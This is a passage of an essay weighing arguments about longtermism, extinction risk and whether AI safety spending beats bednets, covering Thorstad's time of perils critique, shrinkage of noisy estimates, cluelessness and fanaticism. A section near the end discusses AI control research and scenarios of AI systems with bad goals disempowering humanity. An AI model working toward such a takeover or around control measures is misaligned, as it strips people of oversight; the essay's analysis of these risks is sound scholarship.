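The first term is the gain during the dangerous period and can't exceed *v*. The second is the increase in the chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of being safe. This is where a very large gain has to come from. For *r* = 20% and *f* = 10%, Thorstad gets:

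| Risk after the dangerous period | *M* = 2 centuries | *M* = 5 | *M* = 10 | *M* = 20 | *M* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

Reducing extinction risk now produces a very large gain only if the danger ends soon and later centuries are almost completely safe. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only for the weekend, it makes sense for her to spend heavily on getting through it. If it lasts all year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the days she has.

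The hypothesis doesn't need to be probable to affect the expected value. Take a cut of 1% in a current risk of 20%. If risk stays at 20%, the gain is 0.01*v*. If it falls to 0.01% per century after this one, the gain is 20*v*. Someone with 99% credence in the first possibility and 1% in the second should expect

0.99 × 0.01*v* + 0.01 × 20*v* ≈ 0.21*v*.

A 1% credence in safety therefore makes the work 21 times as valuable, and nearly all of that value comes from the 1% case. As with Tarsney's λ, averaging the two risks before calculating the value would hide this.

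*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post responding to Thorstad, makes the same point with published risk estimates. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% annual chance of extinction, which implies less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this annual figure is at least ten times too high. If the annual risk is ten times lower, the chance of surviving that long is 37%. Giving the two rates equal credence puts the chance at about 18%.

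On Earth, a 0.01% extinction risk per century means about 10,000 more centuries in expectation, or 10¹⁴ lives, which is Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. So even their cautious figure requires humanity to be about this safe from now on, or to have some chance of being much safer. With 1% credence in a 0.01% risk and 99% in a constant 20% risk, the expected number of future lives is about 10¹². The benefit ratio is then about 42 for AI safety, compared with 1.6 under a constant 20% risk, but only 0.008 for pandemic preparedness.

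### Evidence that risk will fall

A fall to 0.01% per century would bring total risk down to roughly the estimated risk from natural causes alone. The hypothesis therefore requires human-made dangers to almost disappear. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect this and finds them all inconclusive.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord thinks civilisation as a whole can acquire virtues such as patience and unity, even if individuals don't change much. Thorstad replies that neither explains why this would happen soon or how it would reduce risk by several orders of magnitude. A country with 5% of the world's people bears 5% of the loss from extinction, so preventing extinction would be at most 20 times as important to a government of all countries as it is to that country's government. This is a good reason to doubt that unity would be enough, although a 20-fold increase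 in the incentive could reduce the risk by a factor much larger or smaller than 20.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more detailed argument in 2020 using an economic model. In the model, consumption creates risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their well-being and they have more to lose, so they move workers and research into safety. Under certain conditions, the risk rises for a while and then falls exponentially towards zero.

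Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but has three objections. The dangers that worry pessimists most, engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, come from new technology more than from consumption. Safety research can also be dangerous, because a system for deflecting asteroids could send one towards Earth. And the model assumes that society spends the optimal amount on safety, but each country would prefer to leave the cost to others. The last objection seems the most serious, because longtermists themselves argue that the world spends far too little on these risks.

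Space settlement would protect humanity from a disaster that strikes only one planet. But Ord puts the natural risks over the next century at about 1 in 10,000, compared with one in six for all risks. Thorstad doubts that a colony on Mars would survive a hostile superintelligence or a deliberate pandemic that had killed everyone on Earth. Settling other star systems might give better protection because of the distances between them, but it would take many millennia, which is too late to make the dangerous period short.

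He sets aside a fourth argument in a footnote, saying that it raises too many questions for one paper. This argument, one of the main ones his critics rely on, is that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage all the other risks. *Extinction risk and longtermism* also points out that humanity may face the danger from AI only once. Each century brings another chance of an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, but the risk from AI may not return if the first superintelligent systems are safe or if nobody can build them. The post puts a 5 or 10% probability on something ensuring humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asks why it isn't 0.5% or 50%, the author replies that the figure is a subjective judgement.

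No one has observed a technological civilisation become permanently safe, so it is hard to give stronger evidence that ours will. But confidence that risk will stay high needs evidence too. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, humanity's chance of lasting another 10,000 years is 2 in 10 billion. To put the overall chance of surviving that long below 0.1%, one would have to be more than 99.9% sure that nothing will substantially lower the risk. Thorstad's objections show that the known arguments for safety are incomplete, but they fall well short of justifying such certainty.

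They still leave a wide range of reasonable credences, and AI safety's benefit ratio varies greatly across that range. If Earth's population is ten billion per century and extinction risk after this century is either 0.01% or 20%, the ratio is about 400 with a 10% credence in the lower risk and about 6 with a 0.1% credence.

### The exchanges of 2025

In *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, a May 2025 forum thread about longtermist responses to Thorstad, the commenter trammell claimed that every important argument in Thorstad's papers on the subject "was refuted pretty unambiguously before it was written". This claim is too strong for Thorstad's corrections to Bostrom and to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, which greatly change the published numbers. It is fairer as a complaint about uncertainty, since in Tarsney's earlier model a small credence in a low rate of cancelling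 events can dominate the result.

In December, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued that Thorstad's corrections lower the value of reducing extinction risk by only a few orders of magnitude, which still leaves it very large. He takes Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² possible future people and gives it a 0.01% chance of being right, which leaves 10⁴⁸ in expectation. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ then adds 10²⁸ expected lives. If Thorstad's corrections make this 100 times less valuable, 10²⁶ lives remain.

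The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell objected more generally that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes produces high expected stakes. Calling the time of perils hypothesis "inconclusive" or "probably false" therefore doesn't show that reducing risk has a modest expected value. To show that, a critic has to establish that the most favourable scenario is vanishingly unlikely.

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, replies that his critics assign these probabilities without giving new evidence for them. He breaks the time of perils hypothesis into four claims: risk is now around 10–20%, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and it will then stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years. He sees no obvious reason to give all four claims together a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵. He argues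 that most detailed stories about the far future must have very low probabilities because they are alternatives to one another.

This warning is fair, particularly about the fourth claim. If one century in every hundred carried a 20% risk, humanity could expect to last fewer than 500 centuries, however safe the others were. But the four claims are not independent. Anything that could reduce risk ten-thousandfold, such as control by a single capable agent, might well last. The pessimist also already accepts the first claim. And a smaller fall in risk would still matter, because at 0.1% per century, a future on Earth has about 10¹³ expected lives.

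Thorstad also compares the reply to Pascal's Wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, but anyone can invent another god who punishes belief. Similarly, one could imagine a "time of Carol", in which a dictator called Carol tortures everyone for a very long time, and conclude that survival would be terrible. In the comments, Yetter-Chappell answers that such stories are far less credible than the time of perils. He adds that he only meant his 1% to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade people who think the right probability is negligible.

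Yetter-Chappell is right about the logic: *High risk, low reward* argues that the hypothesis lacks good support, but that isn't enough to make its contribution to expected value small. However, a 1% credence in the hypothesis doesn't guarantee high stakes, because the result depends on how safe the later period would be. If risk fell only to 1% per century, the 1% cut in current risk would gain 0.2*v*, and a 1% credence in that scenario would raise the expected gain from 0.01*v* to only 0.012*v*.

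Another commenter suggests that the real dispute is whether the time of perils hypothesis deserves a very low credence, and would side with Yetter-Chappell if "very low" means below about 1 in 10,000. At a credence of 1 in 10,000, a fall in extinction risk to 0.01% per century raises the expected gain only from 0.01*v* to 0.012*v*. The hypothesis would make a large difference at that credence only if the later risk were much lower still.

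If later centuries are much safer, reducing extinction risk now can still save very many lives in expectation. In an example from a comment on Thorstad's blog series *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the risk is 10% in each of the next ten centuries and one in a million in each century after that, with Bostrom's population of one billion. Lowering this century's risk by a hundred-millionth of its value would then save about 400,000 lives in expectation (the comment gives 1.4 million, which doesn't follow from its assumptions). If the risk stayed at 10% in every century, the same cut would save 10. A 5% credence in the safer future therefore raises the expected benefit from 10 lives to about 20,000.

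Thorstad's remaining objection is that longtermists can't keep replying this way. Each time they answer a criticism by saying that it might be wrong, their estimate of expected value falls by some orders of magnitude, and he doubts that their case would still hold after a dozen such concessions. How many they can make depends on how many future lives they assume at the start. On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, AI safety has a benefit ratio of 4,000. Multiplying by 1% once leaves 40, and doing so twice leaves 0.4. Someone who starts from 10⁵² lives can make many more concessions, but her case then depends on much smaller probabilities.

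For AI safety, a modest credence in lasting safety answers Thorstad, provided that Greaves and MacAskill are roughly right about what spending on it achieves. They suppose that $1 billion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that humanity is safe afterwards, the probability of gaining the long future is 1 in 10 million, and the ratio is about 40 even if humanity never settles space. In Bentham's Bulldog's example, multiplying one part in 10²⁰ by 0.01% and then by 1% gives a probability of 10⁻²⁶. The expected number of lives is far larger, but a critic who distrusts such small probabilities has no reason to be persuaded by it.

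Asteroid detection is closer to that second case. If we have 1% credence in lasting safety, it matches bednets only if the safe future contains about 8 × 10¹⁸ lives, far more than Earth could hold at ten billion people per century. If we give settlement of the Solar System a 0.1% chance in that future, the expected benefit is again enormous, but the whole $1.2 billion programme has only about a 3 in 10¹⁷ chance of being the reason that settlement happens.

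## Probabilities with little evidence behind them

The benefit ratio for AI safety divides a guess by a measured quantity. GiveWell bases its bednet estimate on mortality data, but Greaves and MacAskill have no comparable evidence for their assumption that $1 billion would avert 1% of AI catastrophes. With 10¹⁴ future lives, they get a ratio of 4,000, so their guess could be far too high and AI safety would still have the larger expected benefit. Some critics think this margin doesn't help, because a ratio calculated from a guess is meaningless.

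### Are expected values of the future defined?

Vaden Masrani, in *A case against strong longtermism* (2020), argues that the expected value of the future is undefined because the set of possible futures is infinite. For every whole number, there is a possible future in which somebody shouts that number. In a finite set, we can find a probability by counting. If three balls out of ten are black, the chance of drawing a black one is 3/10. In an infinite set, counting gives infinity divided by infinity, and the answer can depend on the order in which we count. In an endless row of balls that alternates between white and black, half seem to be black. But neither colour runs out, so we can rearrange the same balls with two black ones after each white one, and then two-thirds seem to be black. If black balls stand for futures in which humanity dies out, the risk of extinction seems to depend on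 how we list the futures.

But counting is only one way to assign probabilities. We could give a probability of 1/2 to the future in which someone shouts "one", 1/4 to "two", 1/8 to "three", and so on. These probabilities add up to 1 in any order. A commenter on the post points out that every non-empty set has at least one probability measure (a consistent assignment of probabilities), because we can always give all the probability to a single element. Another commenter, Max, takes Masrani to be making the weaker claim that many measures exist and none stands out as the right one.

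But this is equally true of everyday predictions. Max's housemate could walk in at any moment and shout any number, so even the next two weeks have infinitely many possible futures. Max can still sensibly estimate how many guests will come to his Christmas party, because he groups the futures by the number of guests and ignores what anyone shouts.

Ben Chugg, who gave Masrani feedback on the essay, challenged defenders of longtermism to write down the set of possible futures and the probability measure on it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who agrees with much of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, admits he can't. But calculating the benefit ratio doesn't require a full list of futures. For AI safety, we can divide all futures into those with an AI catastrophe this century and those without one. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the first group has a probability of 0.1% if nobody spends the $1 billion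 and 0.099% if somebody does. Both probabilities are well defined, but it is hard to justify choosing 0.099% for the second rather than 0.0999%.

Expected values can be undefined even when the probabilities are well defined. Suppose future *n* has probability 1/2ⁿ and contains 2ⁿ lives. Each future then adds one life to the expected total, which is infinite. If some futures are bad, the total can also depend on the order in which we add them. Let future *n* be worth 2ⁿ/*n* lives when *n* is odd and −2ⁿ/*n* lives when *n* is even. The contributions are 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which add up to about 0.69. If we instead take two losses after each gain, the same contributions add up to about 0.35.

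A version of the reordering problem does affect expected values, but only if there is no limit to how good or bad a future can be. It disappears if we cap the future at 10¹⁴ lives, or even at 10⁴⁵. Cotton-Barratt grants that it is unclear when we should use expected values, but he thinks long-term effects would still predictably matter more than short-term ones under such a cap. He also notes that bednets affect the far future. If the expected value of AI safety work is undefined for Masrani's reason, so is the full expected value of bednets.

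### Comparing guesses with data

Masrani's second objection is harder to answer. He would accept comparing one subjective probability with another, but not comparing a subjective probability with one derived from data. Max's own example of a well-behaved infinite set, the moments at which a radioactive atom could decay, shows the difference. Physicists can say how likely an atom is to decay in the next ten minutes because they have measured how such atoms behave, but nobody has comparable measurements for AI catastrophes.

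Masrani's proposal seems too strict as a rule for donors. GiveWell's estimates also contain judgements, as Cotton-Barratt points out. One example is how much money other funders will move elsewhere in response to a grant. A donor choosing between a tested medicine and research on a new vaccine has to compare a measured benefit with a guessed one. Even if she refuses to put them on one scale, she still has to decide where the money goes.

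Masrani also objects that made-up numbers can justify anything. He imagines a war over blueberries in the year 254,012,412 that causes enormous suffering. However unlikely you think the war is, he can raise the amount of suffering until expected value favours devoting your life to preventing it. Capping the stakes prevents this. If there are at most 10¹⁴ lives to save, a project is worse than bednets when spending $100 on it has less than a 2.5 in 10¹⁶ chance of saving them all. Without a cap, you have to decide how much weight to give extremely small probabilities.

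A simpler way to handle a doubtful probability is to average over the values it might have. Someone who gives Greaves and MacAskill's AI estimate a 10% chance of being right, and otherwise expects the money to achieve nothing, should lower the ratio from 4,000 to 400. Zach Freitas-Groff (2020) interprets their argument this way in *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism*. He adds that uncertainty about the probabilities defeats longtermism only if the probabilities are strongly inversely related to the size of the future.

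Suppose there are two equally likely cases. In the first, $100 lowers extinction risk by 2 × 10⁻¹², but nobody will live after the next century. In the second, 2 × 10¹⁴ people will live after that century, but the money has no effect. The average reduction in risk is 10⁻¹² and the average number of future lives is 10¹⁴, as Greaves and MacAskill assume. Multiplying the averages gives 100 lives saved per $100, yet the money saves no future lives in either case. Multiplying the averages also overstates the lives saved in Thorstad's constant-risk model, but by less.

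### Shrinking noisy estimates

Even an unbiased estimate can be too noisy to take at face value, as Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued about charities in 2011. Before we see an estimate of a project's value, we have some idea of how good such projects tend to be. We can represent this idea by a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values. The less reliable the estimate is, the closer we should stay to the prior.

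If the prior and the errors are both normally distributed, the best guess is a weighted average. Let the prior have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let the estimate be *x* with a typical error of τ. The best guess is then

(μ/σ² + *x*/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²).

Thorstad's formula for discounting forecasts is the case where μ is zero. Now measure value in units of what bednets achieve with the same money, and suppose the prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1:

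| Estimate | Typical error | Best guess |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.001 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10.9 |

When the error is as large as the estimate, very large estimates change the best guess less than moderate ones do, and no estimate can raise it above 1.21. If we estimated a ratio of 4,000 with an error of 4,000, our best guess would be that AI safety work is about as good as bednets.

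Choosing the project with the highest estimate makes the problem worse. Suppose ten projects are all exactly as good as bednets and we estimate each with a typical error of 1,000. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1,540 on average, even though none of them is biased. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse*. Of Greaves and MacAskill's three examples, AI safety has both the highest ratio and the weakest evidence. We would expect this if noise had produced the ranking, but also if AI were the greatest danger and the hardest to study. Shrinking every estimate towards a suitable prior corrects for the curse, so the conclusion depends on which prior is suitable.

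The normal prior in the table seems unsuitable. It gives a project only about a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of being ten times as good as bednets. Even among well-studied programmes, values vary more than this kind of prior implies. GiveWell estimates that its 2025 grants were on average 16 times as cost-effective as its yardstick. For someone whose prior had a mean and standard deviation of one yardstick, that would be 15 standard deviations above the mean. Like Thorstad's normal distribution, such a prior almost rules out high values before any evidence is considered, so we can learn little from the low best guess about whether the estimate is any good.

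A heavy-tailed prior gives large values much more probability. In a lognormal prior, for example, the logarithm of the value has a normal distribution. Suppose the prior mean is still 1, values typically vary by *s* orders of magnitude, and estimates are typically wrong by *e* orders of magnitude. The expected value after seeing an estimate *x* is then *x*^*k*, where *k* = *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²). With *s* = 1, the AI safety ratios for 10¹⁴ and 10²⁴ future lives become:

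| Typical error | Ratio of 4,000 becomes | Ratio of 40 trillion becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 63 | 6.3 million |
| 2 orders | 5.3 | 525 |
| 3 orders | 2.3 | 23 |

The ratio of 4,000 stays large if the estimate is accurate to within a factor of about ten, but if the estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 1,000, the ratio shrinks to about 2, which is too small to guarantee either clause of strong longtermism. A prior with still heavier tails reduces large estimates less. For example, if the chance that a project's value exceeds *v* falls in proportion to *v*^(−1.5), adjusting for an error of one order of magnitude divides every very large estimate by about 200.

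Past charities help little in choosing between these priors, because none of them could have protected 10¹⁴ people. The effect of the money is also more doubtful than the size of the benefit from preventing extinction. So it seems better to apply the discount to the claim that $1 billion averts 1% of catastrophes, using the record of attempts to make other technologies safer. Freitas-Groff similarly recommends staying closer to base rates. Nobody cited here has worked out what the record of those attempts implies for AI.

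### Simple and complex cluelessness

Shrinkage makes a promising estimate smaller, but it doesn't turn a benefit into a harm as long as the prior mean is positive. A more radical worry is that we have no idea whether the long-run effects of our actions are good or bad on balance.

Greaves distinguished two forms of this worry in a 2016 paper. In *simple cluelessness*, as when deciding whether to go to the shops, we have no reason to expect one option's unforeseeable effects to be better than another's. Greaves and MacAskill think such effects cancel out on average, and that funding AI safety is different because it has an intended effect.

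In *complex cluelessness*, we have reasons on both sides and don't know how to weigh them. Saving children from malaria may make a country richer, which could speed up both medical research and the development of dangerous technology. Research that makes AI systems safer could also encourage companies to release them sooner, and we can't assume these two effects cancel, because they have different causes and sizes.

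### Imprecise credences

Some philosophers conclude that we shouldn't have precise probabilities in such cases. They represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, all of which are compatible with her evidence. One option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every function in the set. Suppose a donor's set contains three functions, each with 10¹⁴ future lives:

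| Probability function | Future lives saved per $100 on AI safety | Ratio to bednets |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 4,000 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| C | −10 | −400 |

AI safety work is better than bednets on A and worse on B and C, so neither is better overall. Under the *maximality rule*, a donor may choose any option unless another beats it on every function, so she may fund either. Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* that this rule is plausible and that, given how uncertain we are about indirect effects, it undermines effective altruists' usual priorities. According to a commenter on Masrani's post, Mogensen eventually rejects the rule as too permissive. The commenter isn't convinced by this objection, because how much the rule permits depends on which probabilities are in the set.

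Greaves and MacAskill accept that strong longtermism would not be determinately true if, on some functions, far-future benefits were no greater than those of bednets. Function B could give this result if every other long-term project also did little. But function C is compatible with strong longtermism. If funding a project loses ten future lives per $100, then working against it might save about as many, and far-future effects would still outweigh short-term ones.

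Suppose a donor's probability functions disagree only about which of two opposed AI policies saves 100 future lives per $100 and which loses 100. On every function, the best option has a ratio of 4,000, provided that it does no net near-future harm. Strong longtermism is then true on all of them, but she still doesn't know which policy to fund. Neither policy beats bednets on every function, so the maximality rule permits her to buy bednets.

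The same uncertainty affects bednets once we include their later effects. If those effects could be worth anything between −1 and +1 lives per $100, the total benefit is between −0.975 and 1.025 lives. Bednets are then not determinately better than wasting the money. So imprecise credences can undermine the claim that AI safety work is better, but that doesn't show that a donor who cares equally about all future people should prefer bednets.

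### How low is unreasonable?

Greaves and MacAskill agree that there is little objective guidance for their inputs and have "some sympathy" with the charge that these are arbitrary. Their reply is that a set of credences can be unreasonable even if nobody has a watertight argument against it. They give an example. Suppose there will be only 10¹⁴ future people, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion would avert 0.001% of such catastrophes. Then $100 saves

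10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ / 10⁷ = 0.001 lives,

which is less than bednets achieve. They consider this combination unreasonable. They also doubt that any reasonable set of probability functions contains even one with so low a result, although they find this less clear.

The example is more extreme than it has to be. Bednets do better whenever AI safety work saves fewer than 0.025 lives per $100, which is 25 times the figure in the example. The table shows what share of AI catastrophes $1 billion would have to avert to match bednets:

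| Risk of AI catastrophe | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹² future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.001% | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 40 |

Greaves and MacAskill assume 1 in 100. The median answer in the surveys they cite is a risk of 5%, and at that risk their assumption has a 2,000-fold margin even in the last column. Someone who accepts that risk and still prefers bednets must think that $1 billion would do almost nothing to reduce it.

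But 10¹² is roughly the number of future lives we should expect if we give 1% credence to humanity being very safe after this century and otherwise assume a constant 20% risk. If the risk from AI is also only 0.1%, the spending has to avert 1 in 4,000 catastrophes. It is much harder to call an estimate below 1 in 4,000 unreasonable. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that the spending would avert 1% of catastrophes also dates from 2021, when they described the field as extremely neglected and the only major foundation focused on it was spending under $30 million a year. The next $1 billion will do less if other funders have already paid for the best projects.

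The reply also considers only small benefits, whereas a critic may think the work does harm. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, objects that it "significantly understates the potential for interventions to backfire". This objection does not depend on tiny inputs. Suppose $1 billion averts 1% of AI catastrophes but causes 1.1% more by speeding up development. At a risk of 0.1% and with 10¹⁴ future lives, every $100 then loses ten lives in expectation, as on function C. Calling 0.001 lives unreasonably low does not exclude this possibility, because that requires reasons to think that the good effects are larger than the bad ones.

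### Ambiguity aversion

Many people dislike not knowing the probabilities. Suppose one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. People often prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single set of probabilities fits this preference. Someone who prefers the first urn when red wins must think the chance of drawing red from the second is below 1/2. If she also prefers the first urn when black wins, she must think the chance of drawing black from the second is below 1/2 too, but the two chances have to add up to 1.

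A donor with this attitude, *ambiguity aversion*, might prefer bednets because their effects are better known. Greaves and MacAskill reply that an altruist should care about ambiguity in how the world will go, not in how much difference she makes. Reducing ambiguity about the world can require accepting more ambiguity about her own impact. Suppose you will already receive $100 if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red. You can then choose to receive another $100 either if that same ball is black or if a ball from the known urn is black. The bet on the unknown urn is more ambiguous on its own, but it guarantees you exactly $100 overall. Similarly, the risk of extinction is already very ambiguous, and Greaves and MacAskill see no reason to think that funding pandemic preparedness makes it more so.

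Whether this reply works depends on what is ambiguous. Freitas-Groff describes a rule by the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler under which we judge each option by the probabilities least favourable to it. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe could be anything from 0.1% to 10%, and $1 billion would avert 1% of catastrophes. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the spending saves a billion lives at a 0.1% risk and 100 billion at 10%. The outcome is worst at 10%, so under the rule we use that figure, and ambiguity aversion makes the spending more attractive.

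Now suppose we know that the risk is 10%, but the spending might either avert 1% of catastrophes or cause 1% more. On the least favourable probabilities, the spending loses 100 billion lives, while the same money spent on bednets saves 250,000. The rule now favours bednets, if we ignore their uncertain long-run effects. Greaves and MacAskill's reply is therefore persuasive when we are unsure how large the danger is, but much less so when we are unsure whether the work backfires.

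They also think ambiguity aversion is irrational. They describe this view as fairly widespread, but cite philosophers who defend ambiguity aversion. Freitas-Groff gives one reason to agree with them, which is that ambiguity-averse people may avoid useful information because it could lead them towards an option they currently dislike for being ambiguous. He also doubts that such people would reject longtermism, and expects them to focus on preventing suffering in the worst futures.

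### Consequences nobody has thought of

Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, without considering that science would matter so much. We may be missing something equally important. In this case we know the action but not all its possible outcomes, whereas Thorstad's option unawareness concerns actions that never occur to us.

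Greaves and MacAskill don't think unforeseen possibilities call for a different kind of decision theory. In their view, our descriptions of the future are always coarse, and failing to divide them further is like lacking any other information. We can include a catch-all for whatever we haven't thought of. They believe their estimates are reasonable once we allow for this.

DiGiovanni thinks the catch-all is the problem. In ordinary uncertainty we can say what the possible outcomes are and how good each would be, but nobody can say how good "everything else" is. He therefore evaluates an action under every way of filling in the gaps that our evidence allows, and counts it as better than another only if it comes out ahead under all of them. In *Cluelessness* (2026), he sets out the argument in three steps:

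1. To prefer one action to another for the good of everyone, present and future, we need grounds to expect that an idealized version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such grounds.
3. For any two actions, our understanding is in fact that coarse.

He concludes that concern for the good of everyone gives us no reason to prefer one action over another. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us.

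DiGiovanni's main example is research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have bad goals. He considers several futures that could become permanent, including rule by AI systems that have disempowered humanity and rule by fairly benevolent humans. He supposes that the research could change the chance of the first by between −2 and +1 percentage points and the chance of the second by between −0.5 and +1. If we value the benevolent future at 1 and everything else at 0, the research changes expected value by between −0.005 and +0.01. DiGiovanni admits that he made the ranges up, and says this is deliberate, because nobody has grounds for narrower ones.

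Made-up ranges can't establish that the true range includes harm, so the third step needs separate support. Part of that support is a list of ways control research could fail. It could make AI companies complacent, or prevent an AI takeover only for a great-power war to destroy humanity instead. It is also unclear whether human settlement of space would be better than settlement by AI systems with other goals. He adds that effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of an intervention, so they will probably discover more.

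DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the unknown good and bad effects cancel, because each effect we discover is evidence about the ones we haven't. If we learn of a new way in which AI safety work could backfire, we should probably become more pessimistic about the effects we haven't noticed, but it is unclear by how much. The considerations we know about are also a biased sample, because people who like to act may notice more reasons to act, while cautious people may notice more dangers.

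These are good reasons to doubt that the unknown effects cancel exactly, but it is less clear that they justify ranges wide enough to include both benefit and harm for *every* action. If we know of one strong reason to expect a benefit and several weak reasons to expect harm, some uncertainty about the rest need not change the overall verdict. DiGiovanni answers that even the known reasons are too coarse to weigh, but this is a judgement about our understanding of AI that others could reasonably dispute.

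Another objection is that someone who treats options as incomparable can lose money needlessly. Suppose a donor can't compare an AI project with either $100 or $90 of bednets. If she swaps $100 of bednets for the AI project, then swaps the AI project for $90 of bednets, each swap seems permissible, but she has lost $10. DiGiovanni replies that this objection assumes she must ignore her earlier choices. If she can consider that she once had $100 for bednets, she can refuse the second swap. This seems right, but it doesn't tell her which option to choose in the first place.

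In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument. One entry, *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that it is unclear when an understanding becomes too coarse to support a best guess. DiGiovanni draws the line where the comparison starts to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, but people who disagree about whether a choice is arbitrary will draw it in different places. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* addresses the first step and suggests that we might reach the better-informed verdict indirectly. Another entry, *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, proposes starting from the reasons for and against particular actions.

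Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition drew 76 essays. The philosopher Elliott Thornley won first place, but the judges withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni and Mogensen were two of the three judges, so the outcome is only weak evidence that the critics are wrong.

DiGiovanni is less sure of the first step, and of the claim that we should not fall back on best guesses, than of the rest. What a donor should do depends on which of these claims fails. If she may set aside the consequences she is clueless about, he thinks she should arguably prioritize near-term causes. If she should form a best guess about all the consequences, existential-risk work might still be the better choice, but she would have to consider far more possible side effects than Greaves and MacAskill do.

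This argument applies less to asteroid detection than to AI safety. Astronomers understand how asteroids move, and it is hard to see how finding one would make a collision more likely, though a system for deflecting asteroids could also be misused. The main remaining doubt is whether humanity's survival would be good for the universe. But the case for preferring asteroid detection to bednets depends mostly on space settlement or digital minds, the futures we understand least. The case for preferring AI safety work to bednets doesn't depend on such futures, but we know much less about whether that work is effective.

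## Very small probabilities of very large benefits

Even someone who trusts all the probabilities in the argument might refuse to act on the smallest ones. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But anyone who takes the gamble will almost certainly let a thousand people die and save nobody.

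*Fanaticism* is the view that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, there is some finite prize large enough to make a gamble with that probability of winning better than the certain benefit. Ranking options by expected value leads to fanaticism unless there is a limit to how valuable a prize can be. Greaves and MacAskill grant that it seems at least permissible to save the thousand, and they consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

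### Pascal's Mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun. He asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal values every happy day equally, without limit. He thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance (10⁻¹⁶) that the mugger has magical powers and will keep any promise he makes. The expected return is therefore 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

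When the mugger was still offering money, Pascal resisted by trusting larger promises less. If his credence always fell at least as fast as the promise grew, the mugger could never make a rejected offer worth accepting by raising it. Bostrom's mugger wins because Pascal gives a single probability that the mugger will keep his promise, however large it is.

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour replaces the magic with extinction risk. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret group is about to release a deadly plague, and that buying a £2 pint would let the brewery finish a vaccine. The descendant gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance and the rest of the story a one-in-a-million chance. With ten quadrillion future lives at stake, the pint saves ten lives in expectation. The descendant objects that humanity is 99% likely to die out later anyway, but dividing by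 100 to account for this still leaves a tenth of a life per pint, or £20 per life saved, which is far cheaper than bednets.

Greaves and MacAskill's estimates give the following chances of averting a catastrophe:

| Work | Whole programme | Chance for the programme | Chance for a $10,000 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Pandemic preparedness | $250 billion | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 55 trillion |
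| Asteroid detection | $1.2 billion | 1 in 300 billion | 1 in 36 quadrillion |

By these figures, a $10,000 gift to asteroid detection has a lower probability of saving humanity than Pascal assigns to the mugger keeping his word. The AI programme has a much higher probability of success. Greaves and MacAskill point out that nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles or a seat belt to drive 500, though the risk of dying on either trip is about one in a million.

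### A chain of good trades

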